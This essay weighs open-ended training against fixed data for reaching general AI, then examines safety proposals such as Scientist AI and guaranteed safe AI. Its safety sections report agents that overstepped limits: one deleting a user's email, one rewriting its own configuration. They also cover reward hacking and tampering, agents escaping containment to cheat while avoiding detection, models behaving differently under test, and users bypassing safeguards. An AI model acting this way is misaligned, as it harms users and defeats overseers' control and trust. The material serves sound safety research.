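Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program that predicts a text well can store it in little space. It gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so a token with a predicted probability of 50 per cent takes one bit, and one with a predicted probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

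Memorising examples is an inefficient way to predict a large text. For example, a network could store the sum of each of the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, but a procedure for addition takes far less room and also works for pairs that never appeared in training. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the team behind that model reasoned in this way, arguing that a model that predicts unseen text well must have discovered structure in it and should therefore generalise better. Human writing records proofs, court cases, repairs and quarrels, and predicting the next line of each takes some knowledge of mathematics, law, machines and people. On this view, a large and varied text already contains the wide range of tasks that general intelligence requires.

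The weakness of this argument is that the pressure to learn a skill depends on how often the skill helps predict the text. The model's error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult deduction, and that learning to make it raises the model's probability for that token from 1 to 90 per cent. The loss on that token falls by 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.00045. The model could probably reduce its average loss more by getting slightly better at spelling and style. So even if reasoning improves prediction, the average gain may be so small that the model learns to reason late in training, if at all.

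### The replies to Ngo

Ngo's readers argued about this in 2020, soon after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could attempt translation, arithmetic and many other tasks when given a few examples in its input.

One reader objected that the field was held back by a lack of computing power and better algorithms, not environments, since researchers already had more tasks than they could solve. The reader argued that nobody had failed to master Go because they lacked a good simulator, and that researchers who struggled with the existing Atari games did not need more of them. OpenAI had not even used all of GPT-3's training text once.

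Ngo replied that slow progress on existing tasks was irrelevant, because other environments might have brought general intelligence closer. He argued that if researchers had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the computing power, but would not know what to train on, environments would become the bottleneck. He conceded that his claim was much weaker as a description of 2020. Laboratories now spend large sums on reinforcement learning environments, which suggests that he was partly right about what came next, although they mostly buy practice in chosen skills such as programming, not open worlds.

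Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had expected general AI later than many colleagues did, in large part because of the hard-paths hypothesis. GPT-3's generality led him to put more weight on the possibility that designing a suitable environment would not be very hard, and he moved his forecasts earlier. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

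They still disagreed about reasoning. Another reader thought GPT-3 had the right environment but the wrong architecture, and that a better network trained on the same text would learn to reason. Ngo saw GPT-3 as fluent but (arguably) unable to reason, and took this as a weaker version of the lesson from chess, which a machine had mastered without acquiring any more general ability. Shah tended to agree with Ngo but would not rule out that further scaling would produce reasoning. OpenAI and others later got much better reasoning by adding reinforcement learning after text prediction, which none of the three had quite anticipated.

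### Scaling laws

The expectation that larger models and more text would keep helping rests on measurements called scaling laws. The best-known one has the form

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values) and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The second and third terms are the extra loss due to a finite network and finite data, respectively.

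*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), a DeepMind paper, estimated the formula's constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. According to the online guide *Scaling Laws*, the researchers trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The guide says the work mattered because developers had been enlarging their models without adding training text. Between 2020 and 2021, the largest models grew from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion, while the training text stayed at roughly 300 billion tokens.

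| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss due to size | Loss due to data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 300 billion | 0.162 | 0.251 | 2.103 |
| 100 billion | 300 billion | 0.074 | 0.251 | 2.015 |
| 1 trillion | 300 billion | 0.034 | 0.251 | 1.975 |
| Unlimited | 300 billion | 0 | 0.251 | 1.941 |
| 100 billion | 3 trillion | 0.074 | 0.132 | 1.896 |

With the data held at 300 billion tokens, the first tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.088 and the next by only 0.040. No network of any size gets below 1.941 on that much data. A network of 100 billion parameters trained on ten times the text reaches a lower loss, using about as much computation as the trillion-parameter network does on the smaller text. The largest networks in the table are well outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, and a 2024 re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues found different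 constants. These leave the ranking in the table unchanged but make the last row's lead much smaller.

Researchers can also use such laws to forecast a model's loss before training it, which is more convincing than fitting a curve afterwards. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the Marin team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a 129-billion-parameter model, and that the finished model's loss was slightly lower.

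But the law forecasts only loss on more of the same kind of text. It doesn't predict performance on new kinds of tasks, which is what general intelligence means, or which skills a model will have at a given loss. When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. A smooth, reliable curve is therefore compatible with both the easy-paths and the hard-paths hypotheses. It shows that prediction will improve, but the easy-paths argument also depends on better prediction leading to broader ability, which the curve doesn't show.

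### Did progress plateau?

For a while, many people agreed with Hughes and colleagues that progress by scaling alone on passive data would "soon plateau". In December 2024, Lee's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described a year in which the leading laboratories had released surprisingly strong smaller models but no bigger ones that were dramatically better. Early the next year, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cited growing evidence that the approach might be "hitting a wall".

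The companies have since published figures that allow a better test. OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a held-out sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.91 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and at 0.76 the number is 2.1. (These losses are not comparable with those in the table above, which come from different text.)

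Most of the fall in pretraining loss came late. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic's losses followed a similar pattern, staying at 0.279 from mid-2024 to early 2025 and falling to 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026.

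Hughes and colleagues were therefore describing a plateau that had already begun at OpenAI and lasted about another year and a half. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures to confirm that pretraining had been useful but unfashionable all along. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact of how the company measured it. He may be right, because the sample of code was small, but the curve from Anthropic's separate measurements also steepened in 2026.

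Capability did not wait for the loss to fall. To follow it over several years, researchers need a scale that outlasts any one test, because models soon reach full marks on old tests and early models score nothing on new ones. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a statistical method for joining many tests together. They assign each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and look for the values that best fit

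$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Under this method, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, because their tests overlap with those other models took. Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic has a version that adds internal tests.

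Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared this index with pretraining loss in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 published his figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
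|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within each company. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. OpenAI also trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Some of their advantage comes from the extra computation they use when answering.

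Epoch AI's own index fits this account. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models. By contrast, the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss in 2026 did not bring a similar acceleration in the index, according to 机器之心's report on the same analysis by Cotra and Denain.

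Much of the progress since 2024 came from trial and error, so not all of it supports the case for fixed data. It doesn't support the case for open environments either, because the models practised on tasks that designers had chosen and that were marked automatically, and these figures don't show an endless search for new tasks. There is also disagreement about whether such practice teaches new abilities or brings out ones the model had already gained in pretraining. Raschka takes the second view, that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training gives the model access to it.

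The prediction is also hard to assess because it concerns progress "by scaling alone," a method that laboratories abandoned before anyone could find its limits. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a result that once took 36 units of computation takes one unit two years later. The prediction is therefore untested if read literally, but it was wrong if it meant that improvements in pretraining would soon stop yielding gains.

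The broader position, which combines a fixed body of data with chosen tasks, holds up best. Microsoft AI (2026) describes building its MAI-Thinking-1 model this way, using a simple approach to scaling pretraining and then reinforcement learning that kept yielding steady gains over many thousands of steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment for a model that scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The model also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments to solve problems, so that skill evidently does not require a training process that never ends.

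Benchmark scores can overstate the ability of a model trained on similar problems. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, a co-founder of the AI company Zyphra, says AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment while a persistent gap remains between those and the real world. He considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization beyond the training tasks. In the same conversation, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes a repeating cycle in which people greet a new model as general intelligence and find it dumb about a month later.

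### Running out of text

If lowering the loss depends on more data, the supply of human writing sets a limit. The standard estimate, from the 2024 version of Villalobos and colleagues' *Will We Run Out of Data?*, puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. The paper projects that developers will be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if training sets keep growing at the usual pace.

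Better algorithms may push that date back. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there points out that the largest models may have used more. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and the results of Hoffmann and colleagues suggest using about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would use about 18 trillion tokens, or 6 per cent of the estimated stock. Developers often train smaller networks on more text than this rule recommends, but even five times as many tokens per parameter would require only about 41 trillion tokens. They can also repeat text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same data helped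 almost as much as fresh data.

Another way to get more text is to have models write it. This risks model collapse, in which quality gets progressively worse as models learn from the output of earlier models. In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated this for several generations. When given a passage about medieval architecture, a late-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

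When each generation of a model learns only from text written by the last, rare patterns disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text, and each generation learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The first sample has a 37 per cent chance of missing the word. A model that only counts words will then never produce it, so no later generation can learn it. Unusual facts and styles are lost in the same way, until only the most common patterns remain.

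The experiment that produced model collapse depends on discarding the original human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of models on the previous one's output, and compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model they could solve exactly, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it was ten times as large after ten. When they kept all the data, the error never exceeded about 1.64 times its original value, however many generations followed. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast. Developers can avoid collapse by keeping their old datasets, so it is not much of a barrier to scaling.

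Avoiding collapse is a modest achievement, though. A model that only rewrites what it has read adds no information about the world, while output that has passed a test, such as a program that runs or a proof that has been verified, adds some. Hughes and colleagues welcome changing data for a related reason. They see it as a chance to turn a fixed model into an open-ended one, while others see a threat of collapse.

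### Openness at second hand

A model trained on the internet may not need an open world, because billions of people have already explored one and written down what they found. Human culture is an open-ended process. For thousands of years, people have invented problems, tried solutions and built on what worked, with no final goal, and the internet holds much of the result. Defenders of fixed data can therefore accept almost everything that advocates of open environments say about where knowledge comes from.

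Hughes and colleagues come close to this view themselves when they imagine a person reading ever more complex articles from one fixed copy of Wikipedia. Some later articles would be harder to predict than anything before them, and earlier articles would help the reader understand later ones, so the series would be open-ended for that reader until their memory ran out. A static collection can therefore support open-ended learning for a long time.

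If that is right, general intelligence may need open-endedness somewhere in the history behind a system but not in the system's own training. Developers have a reason to build open worlds only if the training itself needs them. This defence is limited, however, because a model inherits a culture's discoveries more readily than the ability to make discoveries. History contains few major theories, and Ngo suggested that a model might need thousands or millions of example theories to learn general scientific reasoning instead of repeating existing science.

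### The 1911 test

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He says a system that succeeded would be generally intelligent.

Many of the ingredients of general relativity were in print by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew of a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not explain. If a model trained only on text from that period combined these into the right equations, it would show that fixed data can be enough for at least one profound discovery. That would seriously weaken the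 claim that a system has to learn discovery from its own experience. It would not show that the model was generally intelligent, which would require success in many fields.

Success would be convincing only if the model had no help. Modern footnotes in a scanned book could reveal the answer, and so could a question from someone who knows that the solution involves curved spacetime. If the model produced thousands of candidate theories and a modern physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would deserve much of the credit for the discovery.

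Failure would be harder to interpret. Almost all physicists alive in 1911 failed to find general relativity, though they were generally intelligent. The model would also have far less training text than a modern one. If the surviving text came to 100 billion tokens, the loss due to limited data would be 0.34 using the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, compared with 0.08 for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A failure might therefore be due to the shortage of text rather than to the text being fixed. A more informative experiment would give a second model the same texts and also let it explore, for instance by choosing its own calculations and simulated experiments. If only the second model succeeded, the advocates of experience would have good evidence.

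Hassabis has also described a version with a 1905 cutoff and special relativity as the target, and in May 2026 he said current systems "clearly can't" pass it. Models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but they started from the modern literature and questions mathematicians had already posed. Mentat's *The Einstein test* reports that a hobbyist has tried the 1905 version. A model that one person can afford to train is bound to be small, so its failure would be weak evidence about what a large model could learn from the same books.

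## The case that safety requires tight control of training

Even if open-ended exploration is the best route to general intelligence, it may be too dangerous to take. The argument for tight control rests on three premises:

- Nobody can foresee what an open-ended search will produce.
- Nobody can check in advance what they cannot foresee.
- Some failures are irreversible.

Engineers usually tolerate a few unforeseen faults because they can repair them later. If a failure might be permanent, they have to find it beforehand. Proponents of tight control argue that an open-ended search gives engineers no way to do this.

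In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues defend the premise about irreversible failure. They describe how people could permanently lose control of AI agents through technical faults, corner-cutting or malice. They don't claim to know how likely this is, but nobody has shown it to be impossible. They also cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI above 10 per cent. They therefore invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should evaluate a risk before taking it if the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. Biologists have applied the same principle to gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

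This reasoning applies to any very capable agent, however its developers trained it. The case against open-ended training in particular depends on the premises about foresight.

### Aims, incentives and desires

Clune and Lehman, two leading advocates of open-ended search, also co-wrote an early account of its dangers, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020). The paper distinguishes between what designers want, what their algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue.

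| Level | Meaning | Evolution, treated as an attempt to create beneficial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designers want, including the absence of harm | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | The pressure the algorithm actually applies | Survive and reproduce |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents pursue | Food, sex and other human desires |

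Evolution had no aim, but Ecoffet and colleagues treat it as if it had one because researchers who imitate it hope to produce beneficial intelligence. Human desires differ from both that imagined aim and evolution's explicit incentive. Hunger kept people's ancestors alive when food was scarce, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

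In ordinary training, designers nearly always reward exactly what they want. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy, and if the classifier confuses wolves with dogs, its score drops. In open-ended search, designers often have to guess which pressures will eventually lead to something useful. Suppose a designer wants cooperative agents and makes food scarce in a virtual world, hoping that the agents will learn to share. They might share food, steal it or hide it, and each new habit changes which other habits succeed. The designer can adjust the scarcity but has no direct control over cooperation. Ecoffet and colleagues compare such a designer to an economic regulator or the designer of a huge online game.

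Attempts to use animals for human purposes have sometimes backfired. An effort to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged ecosystems without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Yet breeders can make foxes tame in only 30 generations, perhaps because they select directly for tameness. Developers could likewise let an open-ended search produce agents and then select directly for the traits they want. But tameness is easier to test than an AI agent's safety, and an aggressive fox does far less harm than an unsafe agent could.

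Experiments could partly show how unpredictable these searches are. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running one for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies ended up much alike, the argument for control would be somewhat weaker. Ecoffet and colleagues say the subject has been studied too little for confident recommendations.

### Unpredictability by definition

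Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that no experiment is needed, because unpredictability follows from the definition of open-endedness. They start from the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues and assume that a higher loss means a lower predicted probability. They conclude that

$$\forall t < t',\ \exists t^* > t':\quad \mathbb{E}[P_{M_t}(A_{t'})] > \mathbb{E}[P_{M_t}(A_{t^*})]$$

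M<sub>t</sub> is the observer's model at time t, and P is the probability that this model assigns to artifact A. This means that whatever the observer knows today, the system will eventually produce things that are less likely given that knowledge.

The last step isn't strictly valid, because average loss and average probability can rise together. Suppose an observer gives one artifact a probability of 0.999 four times in five and 0.001 otherwise. The average loss is about 2 bits and the average probability is about 0.8. If the observer always gives another artifact a probability of 0.5, both averages are lower, at 1 bit and 0.5. This error matters little, because the novelty condition already guarantees ever higher losses.

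More importantly, the result concerns an observer who has stopped learning. In the earlier example of designs that build on one another, the loss was the number of steps between the last design seen and the one being predicted. Someone who stopped watching after design 10 has a loss of 90 on design 100, while someone who has seen the first 99 has a loss of 1. The definition is therefore a good reason to distrust a single inspection before release, but a much weaker reason to distrust inspectors who keep watching. Whether they can keep up depends on how fast the system changes and whether they can pause it.

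Surprise is also different from danger, so Sheth and colleagues define risk separately. The risk of an artifact at time t is the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer knows then:

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

An artifact is acceptable if its risk is at most a threshold ε. Safety certification fails over time if one artifact passes and a later one exceeds the threshold. For example, a laboratory might accept up to 1 unit of expected harm, approve a month of designs with an expected harm of 0.2 each, and a year later receive one with an expected harm of 5. The original approval was correct for the designs it covered, but those designs were not representative of later ones.

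A system can keep producing novel, learnable designs and may still never produce a harmful one. AlphaGo kept surprising experts, but it could only choose where to place a stone, so an inspector could know the limits of its effects without being able to predict its moves. This seriously weakens the premise that nobody can check what they cannot foresee, at least for systems with firm limits on what they can do.

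Sheth and colleagues support their argument with incidents involving OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's computer and accounts. One agent began deleting its user's email, even though the user had told it to ask before acting. The software had lost that instruction when the agent's working memory filled up and had to be condensed, and the user could not stop the agent remotely. Another agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the agent's own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks.

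They call such agents precursors of open-ended systems, which is fair for the agent that rewrote its own instructions. Approval before the first nightly job would have covered a system that no longer existed two weeks later. The deleted email is weaker evidence, because the agent was pursuing a task after losing a constraint, not searching for anything new. Any agent that works for a long time could do the same.

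Sheth and colleagues also propose a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly had over 300,000 users and more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days of its launch. An audit of the skill registry found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that a system can grow faster than it is secured, but not that the trade-off is unavoidable, since a better audit might have removed many of the vulnerabilities without reducing the number of useful skills.

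### Does a fixed reward make a system predictable?

Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward lets observers predict that high-reward behaviour is more likely than low-reward behaviour. But observers can't use this to predict how the system will earn the reward.

Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt. It might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. If a room contains 100 grams of dust and each gram earns a point, cleaning the room properly earns 100 points, while collecting the dust ten times earns 1,000. An observer who knew the reward could correctly predict a high score without foreseeing the behaviour that produced it. This behaviour is called reward hacking. A more capable learner can find more ways to do it, so a system may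 become less predictable as it improves, even though its reward never changes.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues add two more ways a fixed reward can mislead. An agent may learn a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it after release. It may also tamper with the mechanism that delivers the reward. If tampering is possible, the strategy that maximizes reward is to stay in operation and tamper. Giving an agent a definite task does not always make its behaviour predictable either. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, described recent incidents in which agents broke out of containment to cheat on tasks that people had assigned them, while trying to avoid detection.

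A fixed reward still helps investigators after a failure, because they can ask whether the behaviour earned a high score. Sheth and colleagues point out that an open-ended run is hard to reproduce, since small early differences can lead to very different results. But fixing the reward alone would not provide the foresight that the safety argument requires, so the more ambitious proposals go further.

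### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to stop rewarding the most capable systems for outcomes in the world. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use the system for research, and it could also check actions that AI agents propose and block those that seem too risky.

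*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies how to train such a predictor. Before training, software would separate facts from claims. If a web page called a drug safe, the data would record that a certain author made this claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would enter as facts. Whether the drug is safe would be an unknown for the predictor to estimate from all the evidence. The predictor is meant to explain why people write what they write, whereas a model that learns to continue their text may also pick up their drives.

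Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never favours one version of the predictor because of the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning towards outcomes in the world. It even rules out choosing between two versions by how they performed after release, a restriction that a company with customers could find hard to follow.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a point that moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. Publishing any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent that the point will move right makes that forecast accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the point to position 5 by favouring "right" whenever the point was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above, and every forecast would still be accurate. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat mirror-image situations alike, so any pull towards 5 comes with an equal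 pull towards −5, and it cannot drive the point to 5 from every starting position. The protection is incomplete because the predictor could still steer the point to zero, which is its own mirror image.

Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\text{chance of a dangerous predictor} \;\le\; C \times R$$

If possible predictors are grouped by accuracy, R is the largest share of any group that would be dangerous before training favours any of them. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were also a billion, the limit would be 1, which is no protection.

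They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to understate risks in a coordinated way over many answers, and that C is small because training contains no signal that rewards the harm. Both are plausibility arguments, not measurements. Training might still favour a harmless-looking trait that happens to accompany dangerous behaviour, and the theorem assumes this effect is limited. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

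Each training run of Scientist AI uses a fixed dataset, and the consequences of the predictor's answers can enter only as ordinary observations in the dataset for a later run. If Silver and Sutton are right that discovery needs constant learning from experience, this restriction could limit what the system can discover. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can help design experiments without being an agent. People can add the results to the next dataset, so the system would learn from experience in batches.

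By late 2026, the theory was much more developed than the engineering. The step that separates facts from claims had a list of requirements but no complete algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, received computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA in July 2026. LawZero (2026) said these would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models.

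Bengio told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global problems, that the same mathematics could turn the predictor into an agent with similar guarantees. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, reports that critics doubt the approach would be that solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) supports the approach but recommends combining it with independent verification and operational controls.

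### Guaranteed safe AI

Another proposal would allow agents, but only with a quantitative guarantee about their effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing cannot provide this guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers can miss a fault, and a system that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

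Even simple tests give weaker assurance than they seem to. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, engineers would need about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that the result would hold only while conditions stayed the same, and that other drivers might become more aggressive once they got used to automated cars.

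A guaranteed safe system would have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can audit. For an agent that must not injure people, the world model would have to predict which actions lead to injury, and the specification would have to define injury and what counts as causing it.

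The proof's value depends on the world model and the specification. If the world model omits a way of causing harm, even a flawless proof will not cover it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to include every relevant future effect and, where feasible, to overestimate the danger. They also admit that specifications tend to differ substantially from what people intend. The same gap makes reward hacking possible, although here people could inspect the specification before the system runs.

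They compare the present state of AI to bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison suggests that theory is worth developing, but an open-ended AI system, unlike a bridge, can invent new things. Proving limits on what such a system is permitted to do would probably be easier than proving that everything it produces in future will be harmless.

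This was a set of research directions in 2024, and for general-purpose agents in the open world it still was in late 2026. Programs such as AlphaProof have made formal proofs much easier to produce, which helps with the verifier, but they do not supply an adequate model of the world or a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues count Bengio's approach in the same family, so the theorem about Scientist AI is one attempt at such a guarantee. The theorem depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested on a finished system.

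### Outgrowing an incentive

The evolutionary example can also support a more hopeful view. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people can understand where their desires came from and question them. Love, justice and intellectual life would look inefficient to anyone organising society solely to maximise reproduction. On their account, nearly everything of moral worth arose because humans went beyond the incentive that produced them. Agents that stuck to a crude incentive might therefore be worse than agents that went beyond it.

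That is a good argument against obedience to a bad objective, but it doesn't show that agents would replace a bad objective with a better one. Addiction is also a departure from evolution's incentive. And people who judge humanity's departure a success are applying values that the departure gave them. A designer who had wanted creatures devoted to reproduction would call the same history a loss of control. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the outcome may depend partly on whether there are moral truths that any rational agent could discover, a question philosophers have not settled.

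### Building understanding into the search

Hughes and colleagues reply that open-ended systems can remain understandable to people. A system is no longer open-ended for human observers if its products become too complex for them to learn from, so keeping them informed is part of the design problem. A system could teach people about its discoveries, draw their attention to unexpected and important ones, and take their feedback on what to explore next. Hughes and colleagues regard such features as minimum specifications for any open-ended system worth building.

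The definition offers less protection than this suggests. A system that became incomprehensible would keep running, even though it would no longer be open-ended for its human observers. People can also get better at predicting a system without being able to tell whether its products are dangerous. A chemist might learn to predict the next molecule in a series and still not know that it is toxic.

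Since no one can foresee every problem, Hughes and colleagues also want safety measures that improve by adapting to new failures. Aviation and many other industries became safer this way. The approach works only if people survive the first failure and keep enough control to learn from it, so it doesn't address the premise that some failures are irreversible.

### Limiting actions instead of experience

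Another reply accepts the need for control but denies that control must restrict what a system learns about. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want to limit a system's goals and actions while letting its understanding be as deep and broad as possible. A predictor could study viruses, financial markets and deception without being able to order chemicals, trade shares or send messages.

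This separation works best when the system can learn by observation. A system that learns by experiment has to act, so each limit on its actions also removes some experience it could learn from. Even a pure predictor affects the world when people read its answers, so Bengio and colleagues would have it withhold answers whose predicted risk is too high. Developers can reduce the conflict by letting a system experiment inside a simulator or sandbox, provided that what it learns there is useful outside and the system stays contained.

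### Forbidding open-ended systems or delaying them

The safety argument can support either the strong conclusion that nobody should build open-ended systems or the weaker one that safety work must come first.

The three premises support the strong conclusion only if no practical limit on a system's actions would keep its failures survivable. That is false for at least some open-ended systems, such as AlphaGo. A defender could restrict the ban to systems that are both general and free to act in the world. But the ban would then be justified largely by their power and freedom of action, and that reason would also apply to many agents trained on fixed tasks.

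Sheth and colleagues defend the weak conclusion and reject broad limits on open-ended research. They would accept looser controls in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery. They leave some doubt about when people must address the risks, since their title refers to deployment but they write that this must happen "before further development". The difference matters because a rule that covered only deployment would let laboratories train any system they liked, and an agent can cause harm during training if its containment fails.

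Hughes and colleagues would not put safety work first, because the right safeguards may depend on how a system works. This is a reasonable objection to finishing all the safety work first, since nobody can test safeguards on a system that doesn't exist. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a workable order, in which researchers study control in representative, low-stakes systems before anyone builds one that could become generally intelligent.

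## What experiments with varied and self-generated worlds found

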